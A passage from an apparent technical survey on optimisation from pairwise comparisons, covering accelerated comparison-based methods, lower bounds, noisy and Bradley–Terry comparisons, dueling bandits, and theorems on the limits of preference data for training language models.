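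Δ/G ≤ ⟨n, x₀ − x*⟩.

Summing over all iterations gives ⟨m, x₀ − x*⟩ on the right-hand side, which is at most R√K. The average of Δ/G is therefore at most R/√K, so a typical gradient has length at least √K · Δ/R.

With a gradient of this length, an iteration lowers the gap by at least KΔ²/(2LR²), which raises 1/Δ by at least K/(2LR²). After K iterations, 1/Δ is at least K²/(2LR²), and therefore

Δ ≤ 2LR²/K².

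The bound on gradient lengths holds only on average, but Jensen's inequality gives the same result. In plain gradient descent, convexity guarantees only that G is at least Δ/R. Each iteration then raises 1/Δ by at least 1/(2LR²), so the final bound is 2LR²/K. The memory vector m adds the extra factor of K. For A = 10,000, the exact method needs 142 iterations, compared with up to 5,000 steps of normalised descent.

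With comparisons, the searcher gets only approximate directions and minima, and the new gradient is only nearly perpendicular to the plane. Richtárik and Mahran show that the argument still works if these errors are small enough. They restrict the plane search to a very large disc, with a radius of at least 16KR, because a larger disc forces the gradient at a nearly lowest point to be closer to perpendicular. They also compare each new point with the old one and keep the better, so that f never rises. The method then needs 10√A iterations instead of √(2A), and the total number of comparisons is of order

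√A · [d log(2dA) + log²(2A)].

Ignoring logarithms, this is d√A. An automated research system called Long Tails found a similar method at the same time, with a slightly larger logarithmic term.

### Why values wouldn't help much

A searcher who can see function values can answer any comparison by looking up two of them. A method that uses T comparisons can therefore be run with 2T values, so half of any lower bound on the number of values needed is also a lower bound on the number of comparisons.

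Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, proved the bound that this argument needs. For A of at least 32, any method that finds a good enough point with probability at least 2/3 for every smooth convex objective must use at least

d · min{d, √A} / 4,096

values. This holds for adaptive and randomised methods, and even if every value comes with unlimited precision.

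Dorn and colleagues use quadratic functions as their hard cases. Each function is defined by a d × d matrix W and a vector u, and has its minimum at W⁻¹u. Each function value gives one linear equation for the entries of W. Since W has about d²/2 independent entries, many matrices remain possible after only a few values. Dorn and colleagues draw W at random and show that, after too few values, the inverses of the remaining matrices differ too much for a searcher to locate the minimum. About d²/2 values are enough to determine the whole function, so the bound for quadratics stops growing at order d².

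The lower bound on the number of comparisons is d · min{d, √A} / 8,192. When A is between 32 and d², this bound has the same order as the number of comparisons the accelerated method needs, up to logarithmic factors. When A is above d², it has the same order as the number cutting planes need.

With d = 1,000 and A = 10,000, dropping all constants and logarithms gives:

| Method or bound | Order | Comparisons |
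|---|---|---|
| Normalised descent | dA | 10,000,000 |
| Cutting planes | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Accelerated method | d√A | 100,000 |
| Lower bound | d · min{d, √A} | 100,000 |

These figures show how the number of comparisons grows, but they aren't estimates of how many a real search would take. With its constants included, the accelerated method runs for 1,000 iterations and uses about 27 million comparisons to find directions, plus those used in its searches. The lower bound with its constant is only 13 comparisons. Counting possible outputs gives a stronger bound here, because a deterministic method needs at least 6,144 comparisons to locate the centre of a round bowl this accurately.

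Within this class of problems, replacing function values with comparisons increases the number of queries by only logarithmic factors. The increase was far larger in the BinaryValue puzzle, where one score could contain information about every position. In smooth convex optimisation, even an exact value gives only one equation about f, and a logarithmic number of comparisons is enough to recover each slope ratio.

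The result assumes that the objective is convex and smooth, that the searcher can compare any two points in the space, and that every answer is correct. The searcher must also know L and R in advance. The accelerated method has no stopping test, so it runs for a fixed number of iterations.

The comparisons must also detect extremely small differences. Even for A = 100, the plane search must find a point within about 5 × 10⁻²³ · LR² of the lowest value on its disc. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and may not resolve such differences. Majority votes over repeated comparisons extend the result to independent bounded errors, but not to smooth comparisons.

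Another condition is that the searcher knows which points are allowed. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization*, Basu, Kerger and Molinaro (2025) study how to find a point in a hidden convex region. For any point outside the region, some plane separates the two, and the searcher can ask on which side of a chosen direction the plane's normal vector lies. They prove that this task takes at least order d² one-bit answers, so cutting planes are nearly optimal for it. They conjecture that a similar bound holds for unconstrained minimisation of convex functions that needn't be smooth.

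### Objectives that aren't convex

Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is NP-hard in the worst case, so theorems usually guarantee only a nearly stationary point, where the gradient has length at most ε. One simple method picks a random direction, compares the current point with a point on each side along that direction, and keeps the best of the three. For smooth functions, it needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons.

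*Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on ε by also estimating how f curves. Its method takes about d²/ε^1.5 comparisons, ignoring logarithms, and assumes that the curvature changes gradually. Because of the extra factor of d, it needs fewer comparisons only when ε is below roughly 1/d², which is 0.0001 in 100 dimensions.

The Hessian is a matrix that describes curvature by giving the change in the gradient for a small move in any direction. Comparisons reveal only gradient directions, but directions can determine ratios of lengths. If two vectors are perpendicular and their sum makes an angle of 30° with the first, the second is 0.58 times as long as the first. Wang and colleagues use triangles like this to find the Hessian up to a scale factor, and then the ratio between its size and the length of the gradient. This is enough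 to choose a step using both slope and curvature. Until the method reaches a nearly stationary point, each step lowers f by an amount of order ε^1.5.

The theorem guarantees only that, with probability at least 2/3, one of the points visited is nearly stationary. The searcher can't tell which, because comparisons don't reveal the length of a gradient. The lowest point visited, which is the natural one to return, may not be nearly stationary. It is unknown whether the factor d² is necessary.

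### Preferences with no objective function

Comparison methods need a weaker assumption than convexity of f. If ε refers to the gap in ‖x‖², the accelerated method works as well on the nonconvex function log(1 + ‖x‖) as on ‖x‖², because every comparison has the same result for both functions.

Scheinberg and Xiong drop the objective f and assume only that the preferences are consistent, that ties don't fill whole regions, and that for every x, the options at least as good as x form a convex set. They replace the gradient with the direction perpendicular to the boundary of this set at x. The direction estimators and the cutting-plane argument work as before.

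So does normalised descent, if ε now stands for a distance. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the best option. With exact directions, (D/ε)² steps lead to a point that is exactly as good as some point within ε of the best option. With directions estimated from comparisons, the method needs on the order of dD²/ε² comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors. This also requires that the boundaries don't become too sharply curved near the best option, a condition that convex quadratic functions, for example, satisfy. Scheinberg and Xiong also give a version that doesn't require D or the curvature to be known in advance.

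Scheinberg and Xiong prove that any method that moves only along the directions it has found needs on the order of D²/ε² directions in the worst case. The exact form of the accelerated method also moves only along such directions but needs only √(2A). The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success. The accelerated method guarantees a small gap in value, and if f is nearly flat around its minimum, a point with a small gap can still be far from the minimum. Scheinberg and Xiong's bound also covers preferences that no smooth convex function represents.

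## Theorems for noisy comparisons

A halving search can't recover from a wrong answer, because it never returns to the half it discarded. If a patient is choosing among 64 lenses and each answer is right with probability p = 0.75, all six answers are right only 18% of the time, so the search ends on the wrong lens the other 82% of the time.

### Majority votes

If errors are independent, the searcher can ask each question m times and follow the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the majority is wrong with probability at most

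exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²).

The searcher needs about ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²) repetitions to reduce the error probability to δ. It needs 25 times as many at p = 0.55 as at p = 0.75.

δ has to be small enough that all the majorities in a search are likely to be right. With 21 repetitions at p = 0.75, a majority is wrong 0.6% of the time, so all six majorities in the lens search are right about 96% of the time. This takes 126 queries instead of six. Sorting 16 responses takes up to 49 comparisons, and with eleven repetitions of each, about 1.7 majorities would be wrong on average. Getting the whole order right with 95% probability takes 33 repetitions of each comparison, or up to 1,617 queries. A searcher who doesn't know p can keep asking until one answer's lead is too large to be due to chance, which increases the number of queries by another logarithmic factor.

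Majority voting turns a method that sorts n items with order n log n comparisons into one that uses order n log² n. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) credits Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal with removing the extra logarithmic factor in 1994.

A search can save queries by treating each answer as evidence instead of settling one question before asking the next. Suppose all 64 lenses start equally likely, and the first answer favours the upper half. At p = 0.75, lenses 33 to 64 now have a total probability of 0.75, and the others 0.25. The most informative next question divides the probability in half, so it compares lenses 43 and 44. If the first answer was wrong, later answers gradually move the probability back to the lower half.

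### The value of a noisy answer in bits

The counting bound from error-free comparisons gave each answer one bit. With errors, an answer gives less. The entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The binary entropy H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. If the answer to a comparison is right with probability p, it has at most one bit of entropy, and H(p) of that comes from the errors, so the answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits about the truth. This bound is the capacity of a noisy channel. At p = 0.75 it is 0.19, so a searcher needs more than five answers to learn one bit.

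By Fano's inequality, naming the right one of M equally likely outcomes with probability 1 − δ takes at least (1 − δ) log₂ M − H(δ) bits. The number of queries is therefore at least

T ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ M − H(δ)) / (1 − H(p)).

This holds for adaptive methods too, because no answer can add more than 1 − H(p) bits to what the searcher already knows. For p = 0.75 and δ = 0.05:

| Task | Exact comparisons | Majority votes | Lower bound with noise |
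|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best of 64 lenses | 6 | 126 | 29 |
| Sort 16 responses | 49 | 1,617 | 222 |

When p is close to 1/2, the capacity is about 2.9(p − 1/2)². The lower bound then grows in proportion to 1/(p − 1/2)², as does the number of comparisons majority voting needs, so no method can avoid that factor.

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) measures sorting methods by the ratio of n log n to the number of queries. Several methods allow each pair to have its own unknown error rate. If every pair in fact has the same rate, the bounds on the number of queries these methods use range from order n log n · (log log n)³ to order n³ log n · log log n, so the ratio falls to zero as n grows. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, the upper and lower bounds both approach n log₂ n, the number of queries needed without errors, as errors become rare.

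### Errors that come back

Majority voting can't correct persistent errors. Suppose each pair of responses has one fixed answer, which is right with probability 0.75 independently of the other pairs. The searcher can then learn at most 120 answers about 16 responses.

Even all 120 comparisons cannot reliably identify the best response. Every other response is worse than both the best and the second best, so comparisons with the others have the same error rates whichever of the two is better. Only the direct comparison between the top two can distinguish them, and it is wrong a quarter of the time, so no method can guarantee more than a 75% chance of naming the best response.

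The whole order is much harder to recover. The true ranking can be split into eight neighbouring pairs, first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Even if the searcher knew everything except the order within each pair, they would have only one useful answer per pair. They would get all eight right with probability 0.75⁸, or 10%, and would get two wrong on average.

In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) therefore look instead for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. If all answers are equally reliable, this is the most likely order. Finding it is NP-hard for arbitrary answers, but when the answers come from a true order with random errors, their method finds it with high probability, using order n log n queries and polynomial time. However, the exponent in the running time is of order (p − 1/2)⁻⁴, and that expression is already 256 at p = 0.75.

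These results treat persistent errors as random across pairs. If a labeller consistently prefers longer responses, the errors on different pairs have a common cause, and the most likely order under the random-error model can be systematically wrong.

### Errors that grow near the optimum

Under smooth comparisons, answers become less reliable as the search approaches the best option, because the options being compared differ less in value. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a correct answer near a tie is about 1/2 + Δ/4, where Δ is the gap in value between the two options, so settling a pair with a tenth of the gap takes about 100 times as many repetitions.

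Jamieson and colleagues prove a lower bound for the condition

P(correct) ≥ 1/2 + min{δ₀, μΔ^(κ−1)}.

The exponent κ − 1 sets how fast the advantage over guessing vanishes as Δ shrinks. Their objectives are smooth and strongly convex, with curvature at least τ in every direction, in at least eight dimensions. Let ε be the expected gap between the value of the point returned and the minimum, for the worst objective and oracle that satisfy these conditions. For all sufficiently large T, every method has

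- ε ≥ c₁ · exp(−c₂T/d) if κ = 1
- ε ≥ c₃ · (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) if κ > 1.

The constants don't depend on d or T.

For κ = 1, which is bounded error, the theorem allows the error to fall exponentially. Each further decimal place then adds a fixed number of queries, of order d. The Bradley–Terry model has κ = 2, because its advantage over guessing is proportional to Δ itself. The bound becomes

ε ≥ c₃ · √(d/T), or T ≥ c₃² · d/ε².

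At this rate, halving the error takes four times as many queries, and reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many. If 10,000 queries bring the error down to 0.1, reaching 0.01 takes a million.

Jamieson and colleagues prove the same √(d/T) bound for a searcher who sees function values with random noise added. Their comparison method, described below, also works in that setting, so replacing noisy values with comparisons doesn't change how the error depends on T. With noisy gradients, the error falls faster, in proportion to 1/T.

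### The proof

The proof hides the minimum at one of many points that are hard to tell apart. Take a cube of side 2s centred at the origin. Each of its 2^d corners is the minimum of one round bowl,

f(x) = (τ/2) · ‖x − corner‖².

A result from coding theory guarantees a set of at least 2^(d/8) corners, any two of which differ in at least d/8 coordinates. The searcher knows that the objective is one of these bowls and must find out which one by querying only points in the cube.

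Let g = τd². Any two points in the cube differ in value by at most 2g, so under the weakest oracle that the condition allows, an answer is right with probability at most 1/2 + μ(2g)^(κ−1). Changing the bowl can therefore change the probability of an answer only slightly.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one answer gives, on average, for telling two bowls apart. For two coins that land heads with probabilities 1/2 + a and 1/2 − a, it is about 8a² per toss. For two bowls, the divergence is at most 16μ²(2g)^(2(κ−1)) per answer, even if the searcher chooses the pairs adaptively. Identifying one of 2^(d/8) bowls requires total evidence of order d, so for κ = 2, T answers are too few if μ²g²T is below a small constant times d.

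A searcher who can't identify the bowl has a fixed chance of returning a point far from the right corner. The chosen corners are at least s√(d/2) apart, so that point is at least half this distance from the minimum, and its value is at least g/16 above the minimum value. The largest g for which T answers are too few to identify the bowl gives an error of order √(d/T).

For κ = 1, the proof uses the capacity argument again, with bowls centred on a fine grid. Each answer then gives a bounded amount of evidence, and the number of grid points grows as (1/ε)^(d/2), so T must be at least of order d · log(1/ε).

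### Coordinate descent with repeated questions

Jamieson and colleagues also give a method that picks a coordinate at random, finds the lowest point along it by a halving search, and then picks another coordinate. It repeats each comparison until the answer is clear, so close pairs get more repetitions and the method doesn't need κ or μ as inputs.

The method would never finish comparing two points with equal values, so the search compares several points on the line. A strongly convex function can't have the same value at three equally spaced points, so if two of them tie, the third differs from them by a definite amount.

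The errors of the individual line searches add up, so the method has to resolve differences of about ε/d instead of ε. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs order

d · (d/ε)^(2(κ−1))

queries. For κ = 2 this is d³/ε², compared with a lower bound of d/ε². After the same number of queries, the error guarantee is a factor of d above the lower bound, while the number of queries needed for the same error differs by a factor of d². Jamieson and colleagues left this gap open, and noted that simple repetition isn't the most efficient way to handle the noise.

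### A region that shrinks with T

A weakness of the lower bound is that its proof chooses g according to T, which also fixes the size of the cube in which the searcher may ask questions. For κ = 2, the cube's side shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4).

With d = 100, τ = 1 and the Bradley–Terry slope μ = 1/4, the formula for T = 10,000 gives s = 0.006. Every point the searcher may query is then within 0.006 of the centre in each coordinate, and each answer is right with probability at most 0.502. Returning the centre without making any queries would give an error of only 0.0018. For T = 1,000,000 the cube is smaller, and the same strategy has an error of 0.00018. Its error thus falls at the same rate as the lower bound. The theorem doesn't show how fast the error falls on a region that stays the same as T grows. The upper bound doesn't show this either, because it allows queries anywhere in space.

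This matters because distant queries can be more informative. Take one dimension and f(w) = (w − e)²/2, where e is either 0.01 or −0.01. Choosing the wrong one as the minimum leaves f 0.0002 above its lowest value. Detecting that gap by comparing the two candidates directly takes on the order of 400 million Bradley–Terry answers. Comparing −1 with 1 takes on the order of 40,000, because the distant points magnify the effect of moving the minimum and widen the gap to 0.02. The number of queries grows as 1/ε² with the near pair but only as 1/ε with the distant pair.

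Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, pointed out the shrinking region and studied what happens without it when the searcher sees noisy values instead of comparisons. For quadratic functions, the searcher can achieve an error of order d²/T if the minimum is a fixed distance from the boundary or if queries slightly outside the region are allowed. No method can do better than 0.01 · min{1, d²/T}. Quadratics, which the 2012 proof uses, are therefore easier to optimise on a fixed region than that proof suggests.

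Other strongly convex functions are not. Shamir replaces the quadratic with

f(w) = w² − ew / (1 + (w/e)²),

where e is again 0.01 or −0.01. Near zero this looks much like a quadratic, but far from zero the term containing e fades away. The two versions differ by at most 0.0001 anywhere, and by only 0.000002 at w = 1, so distant queries no longer help. In d dimensions, with one such term per coordinate, every method has an expected error of at least

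0.004 · min{1, d/√T}

for some smooth, strongly convex function, even if it may query any point in space. This restores the 1/√T rate and raises the required number of queries from order d/ε² to order d²/ε².

Kumagai (2017) extends the bound to comparisons in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*. Two values with independent normal noise can produce one comparison with Thurstone's normal link, so T comparisons are no more useful than 2T noisy values. On the unit ball, the error is therefore at least 0.004 · min{1, d/√(2T)}. For d = 100, no method can guarantee an error below 0.004 with fewer than 5,000 comparisons, or below 0.0004 with fewer than 500,000. Shamir's proof also works for the Bradley–Terry model with a different constant, because the evidence in a logistic answer is again at most proportional to the square of the change in value.

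Kumagai's method compares the current point with a random nearby one, uses the answer to form a rough estimate of the gradient, and takes a step. It adapts the distance between the two points to the shape of the region so that both stay inside it. Its error is of order d · √(ν log T / T), where ν depends on the region. For a ball, ν can be constant, so the method matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. For a cube, ν is of order d, which adds a factor of √d. The proof covers links whose slope is positive and doesn't increase as the gap grows, including the logistic and normal links.

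The 2012 conclusion for κ = 2 therefore still holds on a fixed region. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. For the ball, the correct dependence on dimension is d², between the d and d³ of the original bounds.

### Other link functions

A labeller who hardly notices small differences has a flatter link and a larger κ. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) analyses one method for all such links. The method picks a random direction, compares two points on opposite sides of the current one, and moves a small fixed distance towards the winner. These steps go downhill on average, but very slowly where the slope is gentle and κ is large. The method doesn't need the formula for the link, but its step sizes depend on κ and two constants that describe the link near zero.

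For smooth, strongly convex objectives, the number of queries grows as ε^(−2(κ−1)), which matches the lower bound of Jamieson and colleagues in its dependence on ε. For smooth objectives that are only convex, the general guarantee is ε^(−4(κ−1)). Saha and colleagues improve this to d²/ε³ for the logistic link. The following table shows how much these guarantees grow when the searcher halves ε:

| Advantage over guessing near a tie | κ | Strongly convex | Convex |
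|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to Δ (logistic) | 2 | 4 times | 8 times |
| Proportional to Δ² | 3 | 16 times | 256 times |
| Proportional to Δ³ | 4 | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The convex column contains only upper bounds. Strongly convex objectives are a special case of convex ones, so the lower bound of order d²/ε² for the logistic link applies to both, and the convex upper bound is larger by a factor of 1/ε. The convex guarantee is also weaker because it ensures only that at least one of the points visited is good enough on average, and does not identify which one.

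### Estimating a gradient from unreliable answers

Methods for exact comparisons find a gradient's direction by comparing points very close together. With smooth comparisons, the answers for such points are almost random. Points further apart give more reliable answers, but the gradient may change between them.

Chen and colleagues work out the best compromise. They estimate the gradient multiplied by the slope of the link at zero, since the comparison results don't determine either factor separately. The searcher repeatedly draws a random unit vector u, compares x with x + hu, and records u if the new point loses and −u if it wins. The estimate is the average of these recorded vectors, multiplied by d/(2h).

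Each scaled vector has length d/(2h), which is usually far longer than the gradient itself, so the searcher needs many of them for the random parts to cancel. After T comparisons, the variance of the average is at most d²/(4h²T). The systematic error from curvature is of order h. To make the total error about ε, h must therefore be of order ε, which gives

T of order d²/ε⁴.

If the curvature also changes gradually, the systematic error is of order h². The searcher can then take h of order √ε, which reduces the number of comparisons to order d²/ε³. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 million comparisons, down from about 50 million without this assumption, leaving out the constants that describe the objective and the link. Tao and colleagues' method for exact comparisons found directions in 100 dimensions with about a thousand comparisons.

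No other estimator can improve on these orders. Chen and colleagues prove this with functions that are linear near x but flatten out further away:

f(z) = ⟨θ, z − x⟩ / (1 + ‖z − x‖²/ρ²).

The searcher has to estimate θ, the gradient at x. Far from x, the function has the same value for every θ, so distant queries don't help, as in Shamir's construction. If θ has length of order ε, all differences in value are at most of order ερ, and each answer carries information about θ of order ρ². This information has to cover d coordinates, so an error of ε requires T to be of order d²/(ρ²ε²). Smoothness limits how quickly the function can flatten. If the change in gradient is bounded, ρ can be as small as order ε, which gives d²/ε⁴. If the curvature changes gradually, ρ must be of order √ε, which gives d²/ε³. The bound holds even if the searcher knows the link function and chooses every pair adaptively.

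The estimate also requires a known limit on how steep the objective can be. On a very steep slope, nearly all the answers are the same, so doubling the slope barely changes them. Without such a limit, no fixed number of comparisons can guarantee a given accuracy.

These comparison counts agree with the bounds for finding a minimum. Near the minimum of a smooth, strongly convex function, a gap in value of ε corresponds to a gradient of length about √ε. Estimating a gradient to accuracy √ε takes order d²/(√ε)⁴ = d²/ε² comparisons, the same order as the lower bound for the whole search. An efficient method therefore can't estimate every gradient accurately. It has to take many rough steps and let their errors cancel, as Kumagai's does.

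Chen and colleagues use their estimator in gradient descent on objectives that need not be convex. The method reaches a point where the scaled gradient has length at most ε after an expected number of comparisons of order d²/ε⁶, or d²/ε⁵ if the curvature changes gradually. With exact comparisons, the simple random-direction method needs only order d/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε⁶ is about 10 billion comparisons and d/ε² is about 10,000, ignoring constants. The d²/ε⁶ figure is only an upper bound, because the matching lower bound is for estimating the gradient at a single point.

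Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, give an earlier and even weaker guarantee for a similar method that keeps h fixed as T grows. Their bound on the average gradient length includes a noise term that doesn't shrink, however many comparisons the searcher makes. For normal noise added to the two values, Chen and colleagues show that a suitable h and enough comparisons reach any accuracy, so this limit comes from the method and its analysis.

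### Objectives that change

All these theorems assume that the objective stays the same during the search. But when a developer tunes a setting from user comparisons, preferences may shift from week to week. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) lets the objective be a different convex function in every round. The functions are all fixed in advance, and may be chosen to make the search as hard as possible. The searcher makes one comparison per round.

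There is no single minimum to find, so performance is measured by regret. In each round, the searcher's loss is the average value of the two options compared. Regret is the searcher's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed option over all T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the searcher does nearly as well per round as someone who knew the best fixed option from the start.

Their method compares two points on opposite sides of the current one and converts the answer into a gradient estimate, which it passes to a standard algorithm for changing objectives. The conversion requires the slope of the link at zero, so the searcher has to know it. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d, they prove:

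| Objectives | Total regret | Rounds needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | T^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
| Strongly convex, or smooth and convex | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| Smooth and strongly convex | T^(1/2) | 4 times as many |

The convex case also has a regret bound against a sequence of options that changes over time. This bound grows with the square root of the total distance between consecutive options in the sequence.

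In the smooth, strongly convex case, the rate in T matches Kumagai's for an unchanging objective, up to logarithmic factors. A changing objective therefore worsens the rate only slightly in that case, provided the searcher is measured against a fixed option and knows the slope of the link function.

Distant queries also lose their advantage under regret, because regret counts the error of every option compared. Shamir proves this for noisy values and a fixed quadratic objective. The error of the final choice can be of order d²/T, but the average regret over all queries is at least of order d/√T. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

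## What comparisons cannot reveal at any cost

The lower bounds so far concern how many comparisons a given accuracy requires. With more comparisons, a searcher can get closer to the best option, even if halving the error takes four times as many. Some problems, however, can't be solved with any number of comparisons. If two objectives give the same answer to every possible comparison but have different best options, the searcher has to guess between them.

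Exact comparisons of the responses to a single prompt determine which response is best, but they may not determine the best choice when one decision affects several prompts.

### Two prompts and one setting

Suppose a developer can adjust a setting z of a language model between −1 and 1, and z affects the responses to two equally common prompts. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, the rewards follow one of two patterns:

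| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 3z | −z | z | 1 |
| Second case | z | −3z | −z | −1 |

In both cases, the higher setting wins every comparison on prompt 1 and loses every comparison on prompt 2. A method that uses only these answers behaves identically in both cases, so in at least one it picks the wrong direction at least half the time. Assuming bounded error doesn't help, because an oracle that never errs satisfies any minimum probability of a correct answer.

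Applying an increasing function to a single objective f never changes which option is best. With many prompts, though, each prompt can have its own increasing function, and this can change the best compromise between them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one equals a positive constant times the other, plus an amount that may differ from prompt to prompt. A developer doesn't need to know the added amounts, because a policy only chooses among responses to a given prompt. But the constant has to be the same for every prompt, and exact comparisons are consistent with a different constant for each one.

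They conclude that no method using only comparisons of responses can pick the best policy for every set of feasible policies and every possible preference. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves the style of its responses to two other prompts, and each of those improvements is worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

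The difficulty disappears if z can take a different value for each prompt, since the developer can then choose 1 for the first and −1 for the second. It also disappears if the oracle can judge settings over both prompts at once, since a single comparison of 1 with −1 is then enough. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeller might need weeks to make such a judgment about two language models.

Training trades performance on some prompts for performance on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation, and 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

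### Strategies as election candidates

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) turns this kind of example into a theorem about any pretrained model. The theorem assumes that pretraining has given the model m strategies, such as answering directly or going back to check earlier steps, and that later training changes only which strategy the model uses for each prompt. The model maps each prompt to an internal representation and chooses a strategy, possibly at random, from the representation alone. If two prompts have the same representation, the model therefore chooses each strategy with the same probability for both.

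This resembles an election in which prompts are voters, strategies are candidates and representations are electoral districts. Each voter's ranking orders the strategies by the utility of the responses they produce to that prompt. Unlimited exact comparisons reveal every ranking in full, but not how much better one strategy's response is than another's.

In the simplest case, the model has only one representation and must use the same strategy for everything. The following utilities fit an example that Zhao and colleagues give:

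| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

C is a compromise that is never the best strategy for any one prompt but has the highest total. A beats each rival on two of the three prompts, so a Bradley–Terry reward model that can't distinguish between the prompts scores A highest. The Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, also ranks A first, with four points to C's three.

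A cleverer voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. If C were worth only 0.1 on every prompt, all three rankings would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3, the lowest of the three totals.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, where a model stops to recheck its reasoning, is a compromise candidate of this kind. It prevents some errors but makes many correct answers longer than necessary. They paired correct answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the labeller. Even when they used the shortest available answer of each type, Gemini chose the one without backtracking in 72% of pairs on the MATH benchmark and 56% on LiveBench. This fits the explanation, but the test excluded cases where only backtracking led to the right answer, so it can't show which strategy would win overall or how human labellers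 would choose.

### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

Zhao and colleagues prove that for every pretrained model and every training method, there is an objective on which the trained policy does worse than the best achievable policy by a factor of order √m. This holds even if the training method has unlimited computing power and exact comparisons of every pair of strategies on every prompt.

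The idea of the proof is easiest to see with 100 strategies and one representation. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups. For every prompt in group i, strategy i ranks first and the remaining strategies follow in a fixed order. The method receives these rankings and returns a probability for each strategy. At least one of the first ten strategies, say strategy 7, gets a probability of 0.1 or less.

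Now choose utilities that agree with the rankings. For prompts in group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. For all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences to keep the order. The trained policy's average utility is then at most about

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.

Always using strategy 7 would give 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, which is 5.7 times as much. With √m groups instead of ten, the ratio grows in proportion to √m. The utilities on each prompt add up to 1, so the result doesn't depend on some prompts having more total utility than others.

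The most important assumption is that the model can't tell all prompts apart. If every prompt had its own representation, comparisons would reveal the best strategy for each. For models with many representations, Zhao and colleagues assign prompts to the groups at random, so each representation contains a similar mixture of groups, whatever representations the model learns. The number of prompts must be at least about m times the sum of the number of representations and the logarithm of the number of ways the model could learn to assign prompts to them.

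The theorem also assumes a fixed set of strategies and comparisons only between responses to the same prompt. It describes the worst case, in which a tenth of the prompts account for almost all of the objective's value and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. It doesn't establish how often real objectives are like this. A developer who knew which prompts mattered most could give them more weight in training, but would have to learn this from something other than the comparisons.

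### Errors as a source of scale

Labellers' mistakes can reveal the size of reward differences, which exact answers do not. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare z = 1 with z = 0 in the two-prompt example. In the first case, they prefer z = 1 on prompt 1 95% of the time and z = 0 on prompt 2 73% of the time. In the second case, they prefer the same settings, but 73% of the time on prompt 1 and 95% on prompt 2. The log-odds give the sizes of the reward differences, 3 and 1, so the developer can tell whether average reward rises or falls with z.

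The developer doesn't even need to repeat a prompt. Suppose each comparison is between z = 0.1 and z = 0 on a randomly drawn prompt. The higher setting wins 52.5% of these comparisons in the first case and 47.5% in the second. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the slope of this pooled win rate equals the slope of the average reward times the link's slope at zero. This holds even if the link varies from prompt to prompt, as long as its slope at zero is the same for all of them. Finding a direction this way is possible, but it takes many comparisons, on the order of d²/ε³ or d²/ε⁴.

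Comparisons can't separate the overall scale of the rewards from the slope of the link function. This doesn't affect which policy has the highest average reward, and in training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the developer can compensate by adjusting the penalty's weight.

Zhao and colleagues argue that noise doesn't always help, and prove an even larger loss, of order m up to logarithmic factors, for what they call a Bradley–Terry model "with linear scores". In this version, a strategy with utility u beats one with utility v with probability

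u / (u + v).

The formula is the usual one, but here the strength w is the utility, whereas in reward modelling the reward is log w. The frequencies reveal only ratios of utilities. A strategy worth 0.9 beats one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and so does a strategy worth 0.009 against one worth 0.001. As with exact answers, the comparisons cannot determine the scale of the utilities on each prompt. If the utilities on each prompt had to add up to 1, the ratios would determine them, so the theorem requires some prompts to have more at stake than others.

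The two results are therefore compatible. A developer could use the same frequencies to maximise the average of log u but not the average of u. On the log scale, an improvement from 0.001 to 0.009 is equal to one from 0.1 to 0.9. A developer can't tell from comparisons which average is the right one to maximise.

### When the link is wrong or varies

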